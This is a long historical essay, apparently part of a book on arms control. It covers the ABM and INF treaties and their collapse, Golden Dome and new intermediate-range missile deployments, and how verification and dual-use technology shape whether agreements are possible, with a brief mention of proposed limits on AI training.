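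In March 1969 Nixon moved the missile defence away from cities, renamed it Safeguard and made its main purpose protecting missile silos. This was more achievable, because a silo defence can let some warheads through and still save enough missiles to retaliate, whereas a city defence fails if even a few get through. But in August an amendment to block Safeguard failed in the Senate by only a 50 to 50 vote. Congress kept the programme but cut it well below the 12 sites Nixon had planned.

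### What the treaty allowed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country could keep one site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine into a regional defence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The treaty also banned systems based in space, in the air or at sea, and mobile systems on land.

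The 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one protecting its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Grand Forks site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to shut it down the next day.

The treaty's limits on radars mattered most for checking compliance. Interceptors were small enough to hide, but the radars that guided them were the size of large buildings, took years to build and had to face the sky, so satellites could find them long before they worked. The treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library allowed two large radars and 18 smaller ones at each missile-field site. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over its interior.

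By 1966 American intelligence analysts had counted the launch complexes around Moscow, six of them under construction. They disagreed, though, about the purpose of a second Soviet system, known as Tallinn. Its sites looked suitable for shooting down aircraft but might also have worked against missiles.

The rule on radars later exposed a Soviet violation. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, years before it could operate. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

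### Stalemate and its rivals

Budget pressure made an agreement attractive. McNamara thought a defence against the Soviet Union would eventually cost about $40 billion over ten years, and the United States was also paying for the Vietnam war. He also noted that the Nike-Zeus system the Army had wanted to deploy in 1959 would have needed most of its equipment replaced almost before it was ready. But neither government was short of money for offensive missiles, so cost alone does not explain why they gave up defences.

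Domestic opposition explains more on the American side than on the Soviet side, because the Soviet government faced no such opposition. Nixon's officials expected in 1972 that Safeguard would stay limited with or without a treaty, so he was giving up something Congress might have denied him anyway, with no Soviet concession in return. But many American critics relied on the scientists' claim that the defence would not work, so their opposition was partly a result of the technical stalemate.

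Each side's fear of the other's future system fits the treaty's details best. American technology was ahead, and Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned that the Soviets felt "under the gun". The Americans worried that the Soviet Union might turn its many anti-aircraft sites into missile defences. Each government doubted that its own defence could stop a full attack but was less sure what the other might build in ten years. That would explain why the treaty banned both weapons that did not yet exist and a "base" for a nationwide defence.

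The stalemate was therefore only partial. It made each side willing to give up its current system, but both feared the stalemate might not last, so they had a reason to put the limits in writing.

### Why the treaty ended

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed studied space-based lasers and interceptors. In 1985 the administration claimed that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to test such weapons if they used new physical principles, but the Senate resisted this reading.

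Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze also proposed that defences be deployed only if adding them cost less than adding the offensive weapons to overcome them. SDI never met this condition, which was again based on the cost-exchange ratio. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (June 1989) considered whether tight budgets would force the programme to change its mission.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners shifted from preparing for a massive Soviet attack to preparing for a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, which tested a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The cost-exchange ratio matters less against a poor country with few missiles, because the United States can afford to spend far more. McNamara had made a similar calculation about China in 1966, when he estimated that a $3.3 billion system could prevent nearly all damage from a small Chinese attack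 in the 1970s.

President Bill Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy a limited national missile defence to his successor, George W. Bush. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead that can manoeuvre around defences, as Russia's response to the withdrawal.

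When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it still had no way to stop a large Russian attack. It left because it wanted protection against other countries, and a weakened Russia could do little to punish it for leaving.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. He later named it Golden Dome, priced it at $175 billion and said he expected it to be fully operational before his term ended in January 2029, as Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported.

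The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for 60 percent of this. They can hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys, but the satellites that carry them fly in low orbits and are out of range of the launch site most of the time. A defender therefore needs many satellites to keep one in range, and needs even more if the attacker builds more missiles in one place. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Russia or China could overwhelm even a system with several thousand satellites, and some missiles would get through.

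General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates rest on a misunderstanding of the design. In September 2026 he described a narrower priority for the system, which would first defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he plans to complete this stage by 2028, mostly with existing equipment, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for space-based interceptors by August, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

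In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut Trump's $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee's bill provides $9.4 billion for Golden Dome work that Trump had wanted to fund separately, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. The programme's deputy director said that month that work was continuing with money committed from 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

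Golden Dome could set off an arms race even if it never works well, because military planners have to prepare years ahead for what a rival might build. In the 1960s, the United States began preparing missiles with multiple warheads before it knew what the Soviet Tallinn system was, partly in case the Soviet Union built a large defence. It deployed the multiple warheads even though Tallinn turned out to be weak.

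A stalemate can still support restraint for a while after one side starts hoping to break it. The ABM Treaty survived SDI because the technology fell short of expectations and Congress defended the treaty. But the treaty set no conditions for deciding when its limits were no longer needed, and a party could leave with six months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no such conditions in any of the treaties he surveyed. For a possible limit on AI training, he suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began building one. Russia had much longer to prepare for American missile defences, because the first interceptor was installed in Alaska in July 2004, more than two and a half years after Bush gave notice of withdrawal.

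## How did two rivals come to destroy missiles they valued?

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Unlike the ABM Treaty, which limited defences that neither superpower trusted to stop a full attack, it abolished missiles that worked. Some were among the newest and most accurate in either arsenal, and fielding them had done both governments serious political harm. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

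This makes the treaty the hardest of the five cases to reconcile with the view that states give up only useless weapons. Both governments valued their own missiles, but each cared more about eliminating the other's. That was already true when the talks collapsed in 1983, so the trade also needed a Soviet leader willing to make it.

### What the missiles did

The Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20 in 1976. It was a ballistic missile, which rises into space on rocket power and then falls towards its target. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives it a range of about 5,000 km, three nuclear warheads and an accuracy of about 300 metres. It travelled on a large truck, so NATO could not easily find it. From the western Soviet Union it could hit any NATO country in Europe, but not the United States. The Soviet Union kept another 162 east of the Urals to threaten China.

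Older Soviet missiles could already destroy Western Europe's cities, so the new danger was partly political. West European governments doubted that an American president would retaliate for an attack on Hamburg if it meant losing Chicago. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned in a 1977 lecture that the superpowers were limiting their long-range missiles while ignoring the imbalance in Europe.

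In response, NATO decided to base two new types of American missile in Europe. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile with one warhead and a range of about 1,800 km, and NATO planned 108 of them, all in West Germany. The ground-launched cruise missile was a small pilotless jet with a range of about 2,500 km. NATO planned 464 of these across West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

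A ballistic missile takes roughly ten minutes to fly 1,800 km, while one fired from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. SS-20s in the western Soviet Union could reach West Germany also in roughly ten minutes. The cruise missile flew no faster than an airliner and would have taken about three hours to cover its full range, but it flew low enough to evade most radar.

Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II would kill them before they could order retaliation. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote Gorbachev calling it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet leaders never believed them. They had some reason for suspicion. In August 1980 newspapers revealed President Jimmy Carter's directive on limited nuclear strikes,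 which emphasized targets such as Soviet leaders and their communications. The Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall later said the aim was to make the danger of nuclear war more personal for Soviet decision makers.

Soviet leaders had thought less carefully about their own missile. Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had approved the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from the designers and factories. The General Staff, which planned the country's wars, was meanwhile losing faith in nuclear war in Europe. Soviet doctrine required troops to advance 150 km a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 km a day across a radioactive battlefield, and that most would die of radiation sickness.

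### Deployment, protest and the alarms of 1983

In its "dual-track" decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to deploy the 572 American missiles while offering talks on limiting such weapons. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow would have had to give up hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for ones the United States had not yet deployed. Many officials in Washington expected Moscow to refuse, and it did.

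The planned deployments set off mass protests. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and women set up a camp that lasted for years outside the Greenham Common air base in England. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands marched again in West Germany. The protests did not keep deployment from starting. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved it, the first Pershing IIs began to arrive the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva.

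That autumn was also one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War:

- On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board.
- On 26 September a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.
- In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert, and historians still disagree about how seriously its leaders feared a real attack.

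These alarms are weak evidence that shared trauma led to the treaty, because hardly anyone knew about the last two at the time. They do seem to have affected Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet officials feared an American first strike, and in January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech. But the Soviet Union was then passing from one dying leader to another, and Savranskaya and Blanton describe its policy in these years as paranoia and inertia.

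### Gorbachev unties the package

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The following January he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with the medium-range missiles in Europe. Officers of the General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had drafted the plan in secret. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, Western Europe would lose its nuclear protection while the Soviet Union kept its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the officers did. His spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that by adopting it, Gorbachev trapped the military into supporting deep cuts.

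Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he rejected advice to dismiss the plan as a publicity stunt. But most of America's allies and much of his own government opposed it. In his reply in February 1986, he took up only the medium-range missiles.

The two leaders came close to a much larger agreement at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev accepted the zero option for Europe and stopped insisting that British and French nuclear weapons be counted. But he offered this only in a package that also cut long-range weapons and restricted Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan would not accept the restrictions, and the meeting ended without a deal.

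Over the next four months Soviet leaders became less afraid of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work. Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued in public for negotiating on the medium-range missiles separately. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum recommending separate negotiations. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified papers, Yakovlev argued mainly that Reagan was weak after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and had less than two years left in office, so only a major concession could produce a treaty in time. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed the next day.

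Gorbachev then made further concessions. At a meeting in April, the US secretary of state, George Shultz, demanded that the treaty cover the SS-23, a new Soviet missile also called Oka. The Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 km, below the proposed lower limit of 500 km. Gorbachev agreed. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting because the military was strongly opposed. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

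Shultz's demand was better justified than he could show. A Soviet document from October 1987 put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 km and advised against telling the Americans.

The last obstacle was West Germany's older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. By then both sides had accepted a worldwide ban on nuclear and conventional land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep some conventional ones, but Reagan overruled him.

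### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections a year. In March 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory. The treaty instead provided for inspections of the sites each side had declared.

The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment, with locations, as of 1 November 1987, and later updated them. From 1 July to 29 August 1988, inspectors checked the lists in "baseline" visits to about 160 sites, most of them Soviet. They also measured and weighed the missiles so that later teams would know what to look for.

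Short-notice inspections then made it risky to move missiles back. A team of ten inspectors could land in the country on 16 hours' notice and name the site it wanted to see after it arrived. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

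Inspectors also watched the destruction. Crews blew up, burned or crushed the rocket stages, and sawed the cruise missiles in half. The Soviet Union got rid of 72 SS-20s by launching them unarmed. Each side removed its nuclear warheads beforehand and kept them, as the treaty allowed.

| Country | Missile | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 and SS-5, older medium-range missiles | 155 |
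| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4, a cruise missile not yet deployed | 80 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12, a shorter-range missile | 718 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 (Oka) | 239 |
| **Soviet total** | | **1,846** |
| United States | Pershing II | 234 |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| United States | Pershing IA, a shorter-range missile | 169 |
| **US total** | | **846** |

Finally, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had stopped making the SS-20 but still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The two missiles' second stages looked alike and differed in length by only a few centimetres. Every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one gate, where the Americans could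 measure it and X-ray the cargo.

In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let three railcars go through the X-ray scanner, saying the two sides had not yet agreed it was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained to Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries met at the plant and settled the dispute within days. Richter records no further problems at the gate. He thinks the inspections built trust because the teams came to know each other's forces and formed friendly working relations.

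The SS-25 caused a similar difficulty at former SS-20 bases. Inspectors there used radiation detectors to tell the two missiles apart, because the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three. The treaty also let each side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of missile shelters at a base for 12 hours so that satellites could observe them.

### Why the two sides agreed

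Western military pressure gave Gorbachev something to gain from a treaty. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the Pershing II, and without the American deployments the West would have had much less to offer in exchange for the SS-20s. The Soviet Union also eventually accepted Reagan's 1981 terms, and more. But on its own, the pressure had only led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador to Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made Moscow dig in for a long confrontation.

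Gorbachev's ideas explain the timing better. The missiles and the economic problems were there before him, but his predecessors made no deal. In January 1986 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". That belief comes close to desecuritization in Wæver's sense. Gorbachev also appealed to a common danger, and in early 1987 he held an international forum in Moscow "for the survival of humanity". Private records show that he overruled his generals and hid concessions from them, which makes it hard to dismiss all this as propaganda. The General Staff's archives remain closed, so evidence of its views comes mostly from memoirs and interviews.

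Economic strain is a weaker explanation for this treaty. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media links the Soviet military cuts that began in 1988 to an economy that could no longer support the country's armed forces, and Chernyaev's diary entry also mentions the burden of the arms race. Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race as a whole. But the Soviet Union had already paid for the SS-20s and Okas, and destroying them cost more. Yakovlev's case for a separate treaty did not depend on savings.

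Public protest had an indirect effect. The Nation argues that the activists who failed to stop the deployments in 1983 still shaped the terms of the negotiations. Some evidence supports this. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze both wanted a new initiative partly to repair the Soviet Union's image in Europe as it resumed nuclear testing. In an H-Soz-Kult conference report, the historian Philipp Gassert attributes Kohl's decision of August 1987 to West German public opinion and pressure from the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. Protest probably mattered most once Soviet leaders were trying to win over the same public.

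The sacrifice was also smaller than it seems from the number of missiles destroyed. The ban covered only land-based missiles, not those on ships, submarines or aircraft (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). Both countries kept long-range missiles that could hit most of the same targets. In 2017 the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon quoted a judgement that even a hundred SS-20s deployed in secret would not have had a very significant military effect (Arms Control Wonk, *How the INF Treaty died*).

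This supports part of the low-utility explanation, but it does not explain why Sokolov and Weinberger fought to keep some of the missiles. Geography explains more, because the SS-20 threatened America's allies while the Pershing II threatened the Soviet Union itself. Moscow could therefore destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington and still be safer.

### Why the treaty collapsed

The right to make inspections expired in May 2001, before Russia developed the missile that led to the treaty's end. From 2014 the US State Department reported each year that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to Dan Coats, then the director of US national intelligence, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft,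 and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Coats said the two kinds of test together allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 km, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister. This could not settle the matter, because nobody can determine a missile's range from its canister. Russia's main counter-accusation was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had detected the violation without inspectors, but it could not persuade Russia to stop.

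Both governments had other reasons to lose interest in the treaty. It did not bind China, India, Pakistan, Iran or North Korea, several of which were within missile range of Russia. According to Arms Control Wonk, Russia's defence minister had raised a possible withdrawal with his American counterpart as early as 2005. The United States was more concerned about China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

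The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left on 2 August. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of War, Defense Secretary Mark Esper attributed the withdrawal to Russia's violations, and NATO agreed. The next day Esper said he wanted to put new intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months. Russia's cheating was enough to justify leaving the treaty, but the plans for Asia gave the United States less reason to save it. As with the ABM Treaty, both partners had begun to worry about countries outside the agreement.

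### New missiles in Europe and Asia

In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by its earlier promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles. That autumn, Ukrainian officials said Russia had also begun firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. In December President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had nearly finished moving the Oreshnik to Belarus, which borders three NATO countries.

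The main American system is Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher that can fire Tomahawks. The US Army first took it to the Philippines in April 2024, and in February 2026 the United States decided to send more launchers there (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*). Typhon arrived in Japan for an exercise in September 2025, and China objected (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*).

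A year later a Typhon was at Kanoya, another Japanese base, and the two governments planned to store it at the US air base at Kadena, on Okinawa. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said the move was not permanent (Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*). The mayor of Kadena was not reassured, because nobody had said how long the launcher would stay (Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system*, 2026).

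In September 2026 Russia complained that the United States had sent Norway a launcher whose missiles could reach Moscow. Its foreign ministry said such steps reset the conditions for talks on nuclear weapons "to zero" (Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway as another blow*, 2026). Norway's military said the launcher had been in the country for only a couple of hours, to show how quickly aircraft could deliver it (NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*). Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could wait up to nine hours to reach a site they had named, which is longer than the launcher's reported stay in Norway.

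## How much verification does an agreement need?

In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place. By the time the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, the United States no longer wanted it, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of worry is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons, because monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating often reveals enough to help an attacker.

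The more familiar explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman accept that governments fear cheating, but point out that a government can ease that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons. If inspections did no harm, rivals would have good reason to allow them, because arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

### Watching from outside and going in

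National technical means, such as satellites and seismometers, let a state watch its rival without asking permission. They work best on things that are large, slow to build and fixed in place, such as missile silos. Satellites cannot see through a factory roof, and they can lose track of a truck-mounted missile that moves at night. Governments can agree to make monitoring easier, as they did in the ABM Treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them.

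On-site inspection can answer questions that satellites cannot, such as what a factory is making or how many warheads a missile carries.

Who inspects depends mostly on how many countries have signed. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties check each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, international bodies handle almost half of the mechanisms. These bodies also handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected cheat, perhaps because an accused government finds it easier to admit an international official than a rival's officer.

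International verification bodies differ greatly in size. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

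### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Each attempt at secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is how much better off a successful cheater is than a cheater facing punishment, and *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, compared with having no deal. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if:

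[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward that a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises *τ*, which makes the left side larger. If the rival can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the state that might arm lets inspectors in.

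A deal that allows inspections must also keep the inspected state safe. Even with what its inspectors have learned, the rival must still prefer the deal to attacking or building up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections posed no such danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more inspection until its rival was satisfied.

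The danger of inspections depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else they will see. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are few, large and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without touring a country's military bases. Turning that material into a bomb is quicker, takes little space and can pass for tests of ordinary explosives. To enforce a ban on building the bomb itself, inspectors might have to visit many bases, where they would learn much about the country's other military activities.

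How much verification an agreement needs also depends on how low its limit is. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a ceiling of 100, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power far more if the other side had none.

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real treaty. Suppose that a treaty is worth 10 to each party, before any losses from cheating or exposure. Transparency, *t*, runs from 0, when each side sees nothing, to 1, when it sees everything. The expected loss from undetected cheating is 20(1 − *t*), and the cost of exposing one's own secrets is *E* × *t*. The treaty's net value is:

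10 − 20(1 − *t*) − *E* × *t* = −10 + (20 − *E*)*t*

| Transparency (*t*) | Net value if exposure is cheap (*E* = 5) | Net value if exposure is costly (*E* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −6 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 |

With *E* = 5, the treaty is worthwhile once *t* exceeds two thirds. With *E* = 15, it is never worthwhile, even if each side sees everything.

Satellites or lower stakes could make the costly treaty worthwhile. If satellites gave each side a transparency of 0.7 without exposing anything else of value, the expected loss from cheating would be 6 and the treaty would be worth 4. If the most a party could lose to undetected cheating were 8 instead of 20, the treaty would be worth 2 even with no monitoring. American officials reasoned roughly this way when they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors.

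### Iraq, the naval treaties and the Cold War

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases because it obstructed inspectors even though it had no banned weapons to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of some sites, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

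Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because he feared for his life, rather than to deter Iran with a bluff, as many analysts have supposed. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

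The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's view that safer inspections would have prevented the war is less certain. It assumes the United States mainly wanted Iraq disarmed, but the United States had been trying for years to overthrow Saddam.

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought spies would soon hear of any new one. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 therefore had no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

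Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied inspectors had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused to admit any because its military stocks had run dangerously low. Inspections could have shown this weakness to an enemy, and the head of the Admiralty worried especially about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on a British promise of help against Germany and might have been discouraged.

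The superpowers understood the problem from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate, quoted in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, concluded that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' nuclear missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. In 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, the two governments signed SALT I, which capped launchers for long-range missiles and needed no inspectors. By then satellites had improved and could count silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

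A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind the United States in missiles, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Satellites therefore better explain why SALT I counted launchers than why Moscow agreed to a limit.

The INF negotiations are better evidence for the theory, because both governments changed their minds about what inspectors would learn. American officials came to call their original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors tour a breakfast-cereal factory. They settled for less access and a sensor that revealed little about permitted missiles. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev objected that inspectors of Soviet conventional forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were. The politicians outvoted him because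 they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army but would not change the balance of power much.

Together, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off has prevented a substantial share of possible agreements. But the figure measures only the size of the arms races, and nobody knows how much of that spending safer monitoring would have prevented.

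### Dual-use technology

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, so being dual-use cannot by itself rule out a treaty. They compare technologies on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. When the two look alike, monitors have to get closer. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will see more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

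| Can observers easily tell military from civilian use? | Is the technology widely used? | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Limits that satellites could check |
| No | No | Nuclear technology | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Yes | Warships between the world wars | Limits without inspectors |
| No | Yes | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | Three failed rounds of talks |

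Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets during the 1960s. At first the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. Then it moved its missiles into silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept their well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe say this change had little to do with better satellites, so they explain the success of SALT I differently from the earlier article, which Vaynman also co-wrote. The two explanations are compatible, because silos helped distinguish missiles from space rockets only if the other side could photograph them.

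Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry and from conventional forces, so inspectors learn little about either. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They did not mention any wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

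Warships are widely used and share shipyards and technology with other vessels, so governments had good reason to keep foreign inspectors out. They could do so and still check each other's compliance because heavy armour and large guns are easy to recognise from a distance.

Anti-satellite weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, and inspecting them could expose secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the 1978–79 talks on banning these weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal enough about American satellites to create "an unacceptable risk".

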